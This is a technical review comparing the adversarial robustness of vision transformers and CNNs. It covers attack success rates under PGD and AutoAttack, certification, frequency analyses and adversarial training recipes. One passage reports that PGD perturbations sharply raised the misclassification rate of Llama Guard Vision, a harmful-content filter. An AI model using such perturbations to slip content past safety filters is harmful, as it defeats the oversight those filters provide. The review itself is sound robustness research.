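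More recent work on rounding deals with the output softmax or with CNNs. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) derives a factor for scaling the cross-entropy loss to minimise rounding errors. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in two CNNs that read voting ballots. It attributes them to the limits of the number format when models have become completely confident in their answers. A modified DLR loss overcame the problem without changing the models.

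## How success rises with the budget on ordinarily trained models

Mahmood and colleagues found that PGD with a budget of 16 grey levels fooled every ordinarily trained ImageNet model on every image, so the rise in success is visible only at much smaller budgets. Shao and colleagues ran 40 steps of PGD, and separately AutoAttack, at ε = 0.001, 0.003, 0.005 and 0.01, or about 0.26, 0.77, 1.3 and 2.6 grey levels.

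### The curve for one ViT

Their ViT-B/16 has a clean accuracy of 75.7%. With the formula (A − R)/A, its robust accuracies give these success rates:

| ε | Grey levels | Robust accuracy, PGD | Success rate, PGD | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Success rate, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.26 | 48.9% | 35% | 39.8% | 47% |
| 0.003 | 0.77 | 14.6% | 81% | 5.4% | 93% |
| 0.005 | 1.3 | 6.0% | 92% | 0.6% | 99% |
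| 0.01 | 2.6 | 0.9% | 99% | 0.0% | 100% |

The success rates are approximate because the two accuracies come from different sets of images. Sampling error in the robust accuracy alone could move the 47% by about four points either way.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) checked the same conversion on 36 models and 19 attacks with known exact success rates. The conversion underestimated the success rate by 3.1 points on average, because the attacks sometimes turned a wrong answer into a right one. PGD should rarely do this because it raises the loss at every step, so sampling error is the bigger concern here.

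The success rate rises steeply at first. With a budget of roughly 0.3 of a grey level, AutoAttack fools the model on half of the images it originally classified correctly, and with 0.77 of a grey level (ε = 0.003), on more than nine in ten. At the larger budget, PGD leaves the model with almost three times as much robust accuracy as AutoAttack does.

### The same budgets on other designs

The table below adds three models with approximate success rates from the same tests. ResNet50-32x4d is a CNN. Swin-S is a smaller version of Swin-B, the ViT with windowed attention. ConvNeXt-S is a CNN that uses several features from ViTs, including larger filters and a first layer that splits the image into patches.

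| Model | Clean accuracy | PGD, 0.001 | AutoAttack, 0.001 | PGD, 0.003 | AutoAttack, 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7% | 35% | 47% | 81% | 93% |
| Swin-S | 81.8% | 51% | 90% | 85% | 100% |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 77.6% | 64% | 83% | 96% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7% | 49% | 81% | 90% | 100% |

ResNet50-32x4d keeps 13.2% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 0.001. ViT-B/16 falls to the same accuracy at about two to two and a half times that budget, depending on the interpolation between tested values. The difference between the two budgets is 0.3 to 0.4 of a grey level.

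At ε = 0.001, Swin-S is more accurate than the CNN, ResNet50-32x4d, under PGD (40.0% versus 28.2%) but less accurate under AutoAttack (7.9% versus 13.2%). How the Swin models rank is still unsettled, because Fu and colleagues measured far higher accuracy for Swin-B under AutoAttack at the same stated budget.

At ε = 0.001, ConvNeXt-S keeps 42.4% accuracy under PGD but 15.9% under AutoAttack, which is within sampling error of ResNet50-32x4d's accuracy and far below ViT-B/16's. The PGD result seems to support Shao and colleagues' conclusion that the features ConvNeXt borrows from ViTs help CNNs catch up, but the AutoAttack result does not.

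### Budgets smaller than one grey level

At ε = 0.001, saving the image as an 8-bit file erases the whole perturbation. At ε = 0.003, the largest allowed change is 0.77 of a level, which rounds up to 1 and exceeds the budget. If the original is an 8-bit image at the model's input size, no other 8-bit image is within either budget. An attacker who must submit an 8-bit file can change each value by at most one level at ε = 0.005 and two levels at ε = 0.01.

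Under AutoAttack, ViT-B/16 leads ResNet50-32x4d by 27 points of robust accuracy at a budget of 0.26 of a grey level, by 5 points at 0.77, and by less than one point at 1.3. Its advantage is therefore largest when the perturbation is below one grey level, too small to store in an ordinary image file.

Such small budgets still measure how close an image lies to the model's nearest decision boundary, and they can rank models that all score zero at 4 or 8 grey levels. A perturbation that succeeds at one budget also succeeds at every larger budget, because the larger balls contain the smaller one. The file format does not limit an attacker who can feed decimal numbers directly into the model. But a ViT's 27-point lead at a quarter of a grey level is no reason to expect it to be safer against uploaded pictures.

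### A finer sweep, with early mistakes removed

Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, tested even smaller budgets. They ran 20 steps of PGD at 0.1 to 3 grey levels on an ImageNet-compatible set of images from a 2017 competition. Their published success rates count every wrong answer, including images that the model misclassified before the attack. The table gives the rates after removing those early mistakes:

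| Model | 0.1 levels | 0.3 levels | 0.5 levels | 1 level | 3 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 15% | 60% | 85% | 97% | 100% |
| ViT-L/16 | 14% | 55% | 79% | 95% | 100% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-1K only | 17% | 63% | 85% | 96% | 99% |
| ViT-L/16, ImageNet-1K only | 30% | 71% | 88% | 96% | 99% |
| Mixer-L/16 | 26% | 59% | 76% | 90% | 99% |
| ResNet-18 | 36% | 88% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 31% | 85% | 98% | 99% | 100% |

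ImageNet-1K is the standard ImageNet dataset. The first two ViTs were also trained on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million images. Mixer-L/16, an MLP-Mixer, cuts the image into patches like a ViT but combines them with fully connected layers instead of attention.

Benz and colleagues note that at the smallest budget, ViTs and Mixers can be less robust than CNNs, the reverse of the usual order. In their figures, PGD succeeds on 41.1% of images for Mixer-L/16 and 35.8% for ResNet-50. But these rates include images the models misclassified without any attack, which were 20% for Mixer-L/16 and 7% for ResNet-50. Among images each model classified correctly before the attack, the success rates are 26% for Mixer-L/16 and 31% for ResNet-50, so the reversal disappears.

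The corrected figures match the pattern in Shao and colleagues' tests. ViT-B/16 leads ResNet-50 by 25 points at 0.3 of a grey level and by about 2 points at one grey level. The true rates are probably somewhat higher for all models, because 20 steps may be too few. Foolbox, the software they used, takes PGD steps of ε/30 by default. With that default, 20 steps could move a pixel value only two thirds of ε from its random starting point.

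Success rates also differ widely between classes. With a budget of 0.3 of a grey level, PGD fooled ViT-L/16 on every picture of a screen and on no picture of a yellow lady's slipper, an orchid. Each class has only 50 test images, but the ViTs and Mixers were more robust than the CNNs in at least 945 of the 1,000 classes.

### How a weak search changes the gap

At 3 grey levels, PGD fools both ViT-L/16 and ResNet-50 on all images. One-step FGSM, with the same budget and the same correction for early mistakes, succeeds on 63% of images for ViT-L/16 and 93% for ResNet-50. The 30-point gap between the models under FGSM therefore comes from its weaker search.

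Attacks without gradients also exaggerate the difference. The Boundary Attack searches for the smallest perturbation that works, using only the model's predicted class. On 100 images, Benz and colleagues found that it ended at an average ℓ2 distance of 3.98 for ViT-B/16 and 1.74 for ResNet-50, more than twice as far for the ViT. With the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradients, the distances were 0.468 and 0.371, so the ViT still required a larger perturbation, but by about a quarter.

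A stronger attack can also widen the gap in robust accuracy between models, or reverse it. At ε = 0.001, the gap between ViT-B/16 and ResNet50-32x4d is 21 points under PGD and 27 under AutoAttack. Swin-S leads the CNN under PGD but trails it under AutoAttack. Correcting a PGD result by a fixed amount is therefore unsafe.

Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, used budgets of 1, 2 and 4 grey levels, all of which survive when the image is saved. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet images that all ten of their models had classified correctly, so their success rates need no conversion. These images are probably easier than average, since even the weakest model, with 71.6% clean accuracy, classified them correctly.

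With a budget of 4 grey levels, PGD succeeded on at least 98.4% of the images for every model. The two lowest rates were for CNNs, 98.4% for ResNeXt-50 and 98.7% for ResNet-50, but ViT-B/16's rate was 99.5%, and differences this small mean little.

At a budget of one grey level, the models' robustness ranking depended on the attack. Under PGD, ViT-S/16 was the most robust model, but the ResNets did about as well as ViT-L/16 and better than ViT-B/16. Under FGSM, ViTs with added modules for local detail did best, and ResNet-50 again beat ViT-B/16. Aldahdooh and colleagues nevertheless conclude that ViTs are more robust than CNNs. Their AutoAttack results, in which ViT-S/16 again did best, fit that conclusion better than their PGD results. The PGD attack was also fairly weak, as it used ten steps of ε/10, the same setting as Ma's.

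### A measurement without an attack

All of these comparisons depend on how well an attack searches. Shao and colleagues also used randomised smoothing, which needs no search. The software adds random noise to an image many times and takes the class that the model predicts most often. If the two most frequent classes have probabilities p₁ and p₂, no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

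can change that answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.32. The guarantee holds with high probability, because the software estimates p₁ and p₂ from samples. Ordinary models cope badly with so much noise, so Shao and colleagues trained a denoiser for each one, which cleans the image first.

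At a radius of 0.5, the method certified correct answers on 39.7% of images for ViT-S/16, 34.8% for ConvNeXt-S and 26.8% for ResNet-50. Certification does not depend on an attack, so an attack that stops too early cannot explain this gap. But the certificate covers the model, the denoiser and the voting together. On noisy images cleaned by the denoiser, ViT-S/16 was 64.8% accurate and ResNet-50 47.8%. The certified accuracies are 61% and 56% of these figures. Most of ViT-S/16's lead over ResNet-50 therefore seems to come from classifying denoised images more accurately.

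### The same architecture, trained differently

Shao and colleagues tested four models with the B/16 design that differ mainly in training:

| Model | Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 0.001 | AutoAttack, 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-SAM-B/16 | Sharpness-aware, ImageNet-1K only | 76.7% | 63.4% | 59.8% |
| Distilled DeiT-B | Learns partly from a CNN's predictions | 81.8% | 55.6% | 42.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21K first | 75.7% | 48.9% | 39.8% |
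| DeiT-B | Strong data augmentation | 81.3% | 46.6% | 20.4% |

Robust accuracy under AutoAttack spans 39 points, more than the gap between ViT-B/16 and ResNet50-32x4d. DeiT-B scores slightly below SEResNet50, a CNN with 21.6% robust accuracy. The most robust model was trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. Shao and colleagues compare this method to adversarial training, with the perturbation applied to the weights instead of the image. None of these four models was trained on attacked images.

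More training data did not help the CNNs in the study. Under AutoAttack at ε = 0.001, a ResNet-50 pretrained on 940 million images kept 8.1% accuracy and a ResNeXt pretrained on 100 million kept 6.5%, while ResNet50-32x4d, trained only on ImageNet, kept 13.2%. In the finer sweep, pretraining on ImageNet-21K helped ViT-B/16 slightly at 0.1 and 0.3 of a grey level but not at 0.5. Model size had no consistent effect either. Under AutoAttack, ViT-S/16 kept 48.1%, ViT-B/16 39.8% and ViT-L/16 46.6%.

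Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) trained every model with the same settings in *Are Transformers More Robust than CNNs?* and dispute that ViTs have an advantage under attack. Shao and colleagues instead chose publicly available models, each tuned by its own designers, and object that a shared recipe may suit some architectures better than others. Both choices are reasonable. Comparing public models shows which of the available ViTs and CNNs resist an attack better, but not whether attention is the reason, because the training differs as well. Benz and colleagues concede that in their own comparison of public models, it is nearly impossible to rule out other factors.

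The range among the B/16 models supports Bai and colleagues' concern. Several public ViTs are more robust under budgets well below one grey level, but the evidence that the architecture itself is more robust is weak.

The size of the images matters too. On the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, Shao and colleagues' WideResNet, a CNN, kept 59.2% accuracy under ten steps of PGD at ε = 0.003, and their ViT kept 62.4%. On ImageNet, ResNet50-32x4d kept 3.2% at the same budget under 40 steps. A curve from one dataset therefore cannot be used to predict the success rate on another.

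### Fine detail and smooth changes

The most common explanation for the ViTs' advantage is that they rely less on fine detail. A perturbation is low-frequency if it varies smoothly across the image and high-frequency if it changes sharply from pixel to pixel. Shao and colleagues suspect that CNNs depend more on edges, lines and similar patterns, which small changes easily disturb.

To test this, they ran PGD as usual and then split the perturbation into frequencies with the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses. They kept either a block of 32 by 32 low frequencies or a block of 192 by 192 high ones and added the result back to the image. At ε = 0.01 the models had these accuracies:

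| Model | No attack | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only | Whole perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7% | 55.8% | 33.4% | 0.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.2% | 50.2% | 47.5% | 1.8% |
| ViT-B/16-Res | 84.0% | 79.0% | 7.3% | 0.1% |
| T2T-ViT-14 | 80.1% | 75.8% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 77.6% | 59.0% | 3.3% | 0.4% |

Perturbations limited to high frequencies make the CNN misclassify nearly every image, while ViT-B/16 still classifies a third correctly. ViT-B/16-Res, which takes its patches from a CNN's features, and T2T-ViT-14, which merges neighbouring tokens step by step, behave like the CNN. They are also less robust overall, classifying 27.7% and 12.9% of images correctly under AutoAttack at ε = 0.001. This may be because both additions help a model learn fine local structure. A larger T2T model with ten more attention blocks reaches 20.8%.

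The test is limited because the low-frequency filter keeps only 2% of the coefficients and the high-frequency filter keeps 73%, so the two perturbations probably differ a lot in size. The test also filters each perturbation after the attack, so the results show which part of a finished perturbation fools the model. An attack that searched only among low frequencies might succeed much more often.

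The two blocks also leave out about a quarter of the frequencies. If the blocks occupy opposite corners of the frequency grid, as their sizes suggest, the missing frequencies correspond to patterns that vary slowly in one direction and quickly in the other, like stripes. This could matter for ViTs in particular, because Benz and colleagues saw a tile pattern, with edges along the patch borders, in perturbations computed on ViTs.

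Kim, Kim and Lee (2024), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, attacked selected frequencies. They found that Transformers rely more on low frequencies, which can make them more vulnerable than CNNs to low-frequency attacks. A perturbation budget that treats all frequencies alike would not reveal this.

### What JPEG compression removes

Aldahdooh and colleagues provide further evidence for the frequency explanation. They attacked each model with PGD at 4 grey levels, then passed the images through filters that mostly remove fine detail. The table gives the share of images still misclassified after filtering. In the last column, the attacker knew the set of possible filters and optimised the perturbation to remain effective after filtering.

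| Model | No filter | Median smoothing | JPEG, quality 65 | JPEG, attacker prepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 99.5% | 97.2% | 90.2% | 94.8% |
| ViT-L/16 | 98.8% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 94.0% |
| T2T-ViT-14 | 99.9% | 58.1% | 25.0% | 77.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 98.7% | 61.4% | 27.9% | 85.4% |

JPEG compression restored most of ResNet-50's predictions but few of the plain ViTs' predictions. The perturbations that fool a plain ViT must therefore contain more of the smooth changes that compression keeps. This also reverses which model is easier to attack in practice. If a website compresses uploaded pictures and the attacker has not planned for it, an attack at 4 grey levels is much more likely to work on ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-50. Once the attacker has planned for it, both models fail on most images.

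Aldahdooh and colleagues also plotted the frequency spectra of individual perturbations. Those for ResNet-50 were concentrated at low frequencies, while those for ViTs spread over the whole range. They argue that a model is more robust if an attack has to change a wider range of frequencies. The ResNet-50 result does not necessarily contradict the idea that CNNs are weak at high frequencies, because a spectrum shows where a perturbation is large, which may not be the part that changes the prediction. The filtering tests show more directly which frequencies change the prediction.

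### Shift invariance

A CNN applies the same filters everywhere, so it recognises a pattern wherever it appears. Benz and colleagues suggest that this gives an attacker many places to insert misleading patterns. They trained three small networks, each with about 4.8 million weights, to distinguish an image with a vertical black stripe from one with a horizontal stripe. The perturbation for the CNN repeated stripes across the whole picture, while the one for a fully connected network had a single stripe in the centre.

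The Carlini–Wagner attack needed perturbations with an average ℓ2 norm of 12.6 for the CNN, 25.1 for the fully connected network and 27.8 for the ViT. The dataset contained only two images, so the example illustrates the idea but doesn't test it on photographs. Benz and colleagues themselves call the link vague.

### Massive activations

A more recent explanation involves massive activations, a handful of hidden values that grow orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) studied these values in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*. In the ViT they examined most closely, the massive activations sit in the class token. As training continued long after test accuracy had levelled off, the activations grew and the models became more robust, although they never trained on attacked images.

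The proposed mechanism is geometric. Many neurons switch between two linear pieces, for example from off to on, when w · x + b crosses zero. The distance from a hidden vector x to that switching point is

|w · x + b| / ‖w‖.

If one entry of x is huge and w gives it enough weight, this distance is large for most neurons. A small change to the image then flips few of them, so the model behaves almost linearly around that image. Fahradyan and colleagues prove a version of this for fully connected networks with residual connections. The proof does not cover attention or normalisation, which ViTs use.

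They tested the idea by setting activations to zero in a small ViT trained on CIFAR-10:

| ViT Tiny | Clean accuracy | Predictions unchanged under attack | Switching boundaries near an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 71.88% | 39.84% | 47.6 |
| Four largest activations set to zero | 59.38% | 21.88% | 62.0 |
| Four random activations set to zero | 71.72% | 38.75% | 47.2 |

The middle measure counts any prediction that the attack leaves unchanged, whether right or wrong. Fahradyan and colleagues chose it because removing the activations also harms clean accuracy. The percentages for the first two rows are multiples of 1/128, so the sample may have been as small as 128 images. Even with that few images, chance alone would be unlikely to produce a fall of 18 points.

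The result shows that these activations support the model's stability, but they may not do so only through geometry. Removing four important values damages the model, and inputs may be closer to a damaged model's decision boundaries for other reasons. The activations may also act through normalisation, which divides a token by its overall size, so one huge entry shrinks all the others along with any perturbation they carry.

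Massive activations alone can't explain an advantage of ViTs over CNNs, because Fahradyan and colleagues also found them in a ResNet-18. The activations reached about 15,000 in the ResNet-18, compared with 2,000 in a small ViT.

### More data and newer models

The ViTs in these sweeps date from 2020 and 2021. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 models that had trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, including newer ViTs such as DINOv2 and SigLIP 2. On average, the success rate of their attacks followed

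success rate in per cent = 55.5 − 3.16 · log₁₀(number of training images).

The formula predicts that the success rate falls by about three points with each tenfold increase in data, and from 36% to 23% between the smallest dataset and the largest. The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest rate, 10.3%, although SigLIP was trained on roughly 155 times as much data. Models trained on larger datasets also tend to be larger, and the formula does not separate the two effects. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a fall of 13.4 points.

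These figures can't be placed on the ε curve because the attacks had no norm bound. The attacks were coloured masks, inserted objects, blur, artistic renditions and similar changes, made without gradients. The figures are consistent with the finding that extra data left CNNs no more robust to AutoAttack, because resisting a visible mask is a different ability from resisting a perturbation optimised against the model's weights.

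Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, often use a ViT to read the image. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) tested two of them with PGD, using 500 questions and budgets from 2 to 255 grey levels. LLaVA-1.5-13B's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 80.4% at 2 grey levels, 76.8% at 16 and 51.4% at 255. The attack's success rate at 16 grey levels was therefore about 12%, whereas ordinary ViT classifiers fail on every image at that budget.

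LLaVA's results do not show that its encoder is robust. With a budget of 255 grey levels, the ball contains every valid image, including a blank one, so a good attack could remove all information from the picture. Either the attack was weak or the model could guess many answers from the question alone. The scoring was also lenient, accepting any answer that contained a correct one or formed part of it.

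The results for the other model, Llama 3.2 Vision, show more clearly that the search was weak. The attack reduced accuracy from 42.8% to 32.4% with a budget of 4 grey levels, but only to 37.4% with a budget of 128. A thorough attack could not do worse with a larger budget. Sampling error may account for part of the difference. The model's accuracy on clean images was also far below the 75.2% that Meta reports, a gap that Fox and colleagues attribute mainly to their setup.

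They also cite Meta's test of Llama Guard Vision, a harmful-content filter built on the same model family, in which PGD at 8 grey levels raised the rate at which the filter misclassified harmful content from 21% to 70%. Models of this kind can fail at ordinary budgets when the attack has a well-defined target.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile*, attacked only the image encoder. Their version of PGD does not use the question and moves the encoder's output as far as possible from its output for the original image. On TextCaps, which tests reading text in photographs, the attack lowered the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7b from 52% to 19%. On questions about birds, accuracy fell only from 58% to 54%. The bird results are all even percentages, so the test may have had only 50 questions. If so, the true effect could be much larger than the measured one.

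Xu and colleagues varied ε from 1 to 8 grey levels but also raised the number of steps from 100 to 500. Kurakin and colleagues likewise increased the number of steps with ε. Results for these newer encoders would be easier to compare with those for the older ViTs if a sweep used a fixed, sufficient number of steps and budgets below one grey level.

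## How adversarial training changes what a budget can do

At 4 grey levels, a strong attack fools an ordinarily trained ViT on nearly every image. Adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images, makes such attacks succeed much less often. Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*, trained ViT-B/16 on ImageNet both ways. 40 steps of PGD at 4 grey levels reduced the ordinary model's accuracy from 82.64% to zero. The adversarially trained model was less accurate on clean images, at 76.88%, but its accuracy was still 56.19% under the same attack. AutoAttack combined with a further targeted attack lowered that to 54.15%, which means it fooled the model on about 30% of the images it had classified correctly.

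### PGD inside the training loop

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss over the training images small. Adversarial training replaces each image's loss with the highest loss in the norm ball around it:

minimise over θ the average over all (x, y) of max L(x + δ, y; θ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε inside the maximum.

PGD approximates the inner maximum. For each batch of training images, the software does the following:

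1. It holds the weights fixed and runs a few PGD steps on every image, with the usual projection.
2. It computes the loss on the attacked images, using the original labels.
3. It changes the weights to lower that loss and discards the attacked images.

Adversarial training needs a new attack for each batch because the weights have changed since the last one. Each attack step adds a forward and a backward pass, so two steps roughly triple the compute needed for training, and ten steps multiply it by about eleven. Training attacks therefore use far fewer steps than test attacks. Rebuffi and colleagues used two steps in training and 40 in the test.

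An attack with few steps does less harm in training than in a test, because the model sees each photograph many times during training and the attack only has to find perturbations that the model currently handles badly. In a test, every adversarial image that the attack misses inflates the robust accuracy.

One attack step during training can be too few, however. Rebuffi and colleagues tried two one-step methods on a variant of their model, and robust accuracy was 0.00% with both. It was 49.87% with two steps and 50.27% with five. They suspect catastrophic overfitting, in which the model learns to withstand the single-step attack but not other attacks.

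The failure is sometimes less obvious. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) trained the large XCiT-L12 with one attack step. Its robust accuracy under ten-step PGD was 52.22%, slightly above the 51.50% of the smaller XCiT-M12, but under APGD it fell below the smaller model, at 46.14% against 47.58%. Training XCiT-L12 with two steps raised its robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 43.78% to 47.60%.

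### Why 4 and 8 grey levels

Most studies train and test with ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, and they mostly justify these budgets by precedent. Rebuffi and colleagues call 4/255 the most common setup for ImageNet, and Debenedetti and colleagues chose it as the most studied one. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, reinforces the convention by ranking CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 and flagging entries that used 0.031 (7.9/255).

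A smaller budget may suit ImageNet because its larger images let more small changes add up and many of its classes differ only in fine detail. But these reasons don't explain why the budget should be 4 rather than 3 or 6, and Liang and colleagues' doubts about the common value of 0.03 apply here too.

### The first recipes for ViTs

The usual way to train a ViT includes heavy data augmentation, which means mixing, distorting or partly erasing the training images. Debenedetti and colleagues found that this works badly in adversarial training. They used XCiT, a ViT variant whose attention mixes feature channels instead of tokens. With the usual recipe, XCiT-S12 reached a robust accuracy of 28.70% on ImageNet, well below the 35.51% of a ResNet-50, although XCiT is the more accurate of the two after ordinary training. Three changes, added one after another, closed the gap:

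| XCiT-S12 on ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Usual ViT recipe | 71.68% | 28.70% |
| ε rises gradually over the first 10 epochs | 71.98% | 29.36% |
| Light augmentation only | 71.70% | 38.78% |
| Weight decay of 0.5 instead of 0.05 | 72.34% | 41.78% |

Weight decay pulls all the weights towards zero during training. Gradually raising ε contributed little here, although it added 4.4 points in a preliminary test with a smaller model on 100 classes. Most of the gain came from dropping the heavy augmentation. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that the attack already makes training so difficult that heavily altered images use up the model's capacity with little benefit. They also found that short attacks were more effective throughout training with the light recipe, so the model learned from harder examples.

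The recipe also works for CNNs. It raised DeiT-S, a ViT, from 32.70% to 37.90%, but the best small model was ConvNeXt-T, a CNN, at 44.44%. ConvNeXt-T had failed to train with heavy augmentation.

In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained models mainly on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Their ViT-B performed poorly when trained from random weights, even on its training images. Pretraining on unperturbed ImageNet images raised its robust accuracy under AutoAttack by about 16 percentage points. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has more than ten times as many images, brought no further improvement.

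They also found gradient clipping essential for some designs. This technique scales down the gradient for the weights whenever its length exceeds 1, and has nothing to do with clipping pixel values. Without it, the gradient exploded at the start of training, and two of the three models ended up guessing among the ten classes:

| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255, AutoAttack | Without gradient clipping | With gradient clipping |
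|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 10.00% | 48.33% |
| DeiT-S | 10.00% | 47.26% |
| Swin-B | 44.90% | 45.28% |

Mo and colleagues added two methods that use the structure of a ViT early in training. One randomly blocks the gradient through some attention blocks, and the other randomly removes the perturbation from some patches. Like the gradual rise in ε, the second method weakens the attack at first, but it does so by attacking fewer patches instead of making each change smaller.

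### Where the recipes disagree

Mo and colleagues found that CutMix and Mixup, two ways of combining training images, made ViT-B more robust, while Debenedetti and colleagues did better without them. Rebuffi and colleagues then used heavy augmentation on ViT-B/16 and beat the best XCiT by 6.55 points. They conclude that large models still benefit from heavy augmentation. But their model also trained for about three times as many epochs, and longer training may be what makes heavy augmentation effective.

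Studies also disagree about the best optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights. Mo and colleagues found that ViT-B reached a robust accuracy of 49.06% with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), compared with 46.16% with AdamW, the usual choice for ViTs. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues reported that their ViT reached a clean accuracy of only 75.06% on CIFAR-10 with SGD, compared with 94.35% with an optimiser called Lion. Mo and colleagues started from pretrained weights, which may explain why SGD worked for them. A setting that helped in one of these studies is only a reasonable first guess for another model.

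Later work continues to adapt adversarial training to ViTs. *MIMIR* (Xu, Yu and colleagues) reports that two leading adversarial training methods, Generalist and DBAT, are poorly suited to ViTs. *SAFER* (Gopal, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that ViTs are especially prone to overfitting on the attacked training images, and fine-tunes only selected layers to limit it.

*Towards Robust Vision Transformers* (CVPR 2026) examines how the gradient travels through adversarially trained ViTs and finds that the residual path, which carries a block's input past the attention step, is a major source of useful information for the attacker. This fits the earlier argument that saturated attention cannot block the gradient while that path is open. The paper also finds that early layers rely more on relations across the whole image than on local ones, which may make ViTs a poor match for added CNN components.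 It proposes a two-stage training scheme and reports higher robustness and better generalisation for several ViT variants and training methods.

### From 29% to 71% on ImageNet

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, made the largest advance by training much larger models on far more images. Their biggest model, ViT-g/14, has about a billion parameters and kept 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, more than 11 points above the previous record. *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, a broad comparison from August 2025, still referred readers to this work for models larger than those it covered.

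The table shows how ViTs improved at 4 grey levels. The success rates follow from the two accuracies.

| Model | Year | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12, usual recipe | 2022 | 71.7% | 28.7% | 60% |
| XCiT-S12, light recipe | 2022 | 72.3% | 41.8% | 42% |
| XCiT-L12, light recipe | 2022 | 73.8% | 47.6% | 35% |
| ViT-B/16, Rebuffi and colleagues | 2022 | 76.6% | 53.5% | 30% |
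| Swin-L | 2023 | 78.9% | 59.6% | 24% |
| ViT-g/14, Wang and colleagues | 2024 | 83.9% | 71.0% | 15% |

The ViT-B/16 figures come from Wang and colleagues' comparison on RobustBench's 5,000 test images, and differ slightly from those that Rebuffi and colleagues reported.

Training at this scale with full-sized images and several attack steps would have taken about 20 times as much compute as Wang and colleagues used. They avoided most of that by training in stages. They first trained ViT-g/14 on 5.12 billion samples at 84 by 84 pixels. The model's patches are 14 pixels wide, so each image gives 36 tokens instead of the 256 at 224 pixels. They then trained it for a much shorter stage on full-sized images with three attack steps, followed by a brief stage at 336 pixels.

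In tests with ViT-B/16, weakening the attack from three steps to one during the long first stage of training left the final robust accuracy under PGD unchanged at 52.5%. Using a single step in the short final stage lowered it to 50.6%.

Most images from the web have captions but no class labels. The model learned to match each of these images to its caption, which a fixed text encoder turned into a vector. PGD therefore searched for perturbations that disrupted the match between image and caption.

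Wang and colleagues also varied the size of the model and the training data:

| Model | Data added to ImageNet-1K | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | None | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | None | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | None | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 80.5% | 62.2% |
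| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 83.3% | 68.2% |

Without extra data, the much larger ViT-H performed almost no better than ViT-L. The models with more data also trained for longer, so the table overstates the effect of the data alone. With the same number of training samples, adding ImageNet-21K raised ViT-L/16's robust accuracy from 54.7% to 56.1%. Under ordinary training, by contrast, additional data did not make CNNs more robust to AutoAttack.

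### ViTs and CNNs at the same budget

Wang and colleagues trained ConvNeXt, a CNN, with the same method. On ImageNet alone, ConvNeXt-B scored 54.2%, compared with 52.5% for ViT-B/16. With 400 million web images added, ViT-L/16 scored 62.2%, compared with 58.5% for ConvNeXt-L. The ViT outperformed the CNN only with a larger model and much more data.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) supports this at a smaller scale. It fine-tuned 40 pretrained models, with 5 to 90 million parameters, on six small datasets, using ten steps of APGD at 4/255. It then tested them on clean images, on common distortions such as blur, and under AutoAttack in three norms. A CNN scored highest on every dataset. The best model overall was a ConvNeXt-B pretrained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with an average accuracy of about 66% over all datasets and tests.

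Pretrained models that were already robust ranked highest when fine-tuning was brief or changed only the last layer, but after 50 epochs of fine-tuning the whole network, the best of them ranked ninth. These rankings combine results on norm-bounded attacks with clean accuracy and everyday distortions, so they don't show which design resists PGD best. They still weaken any general claim that a ViT is the more robust choice for a small dataset.

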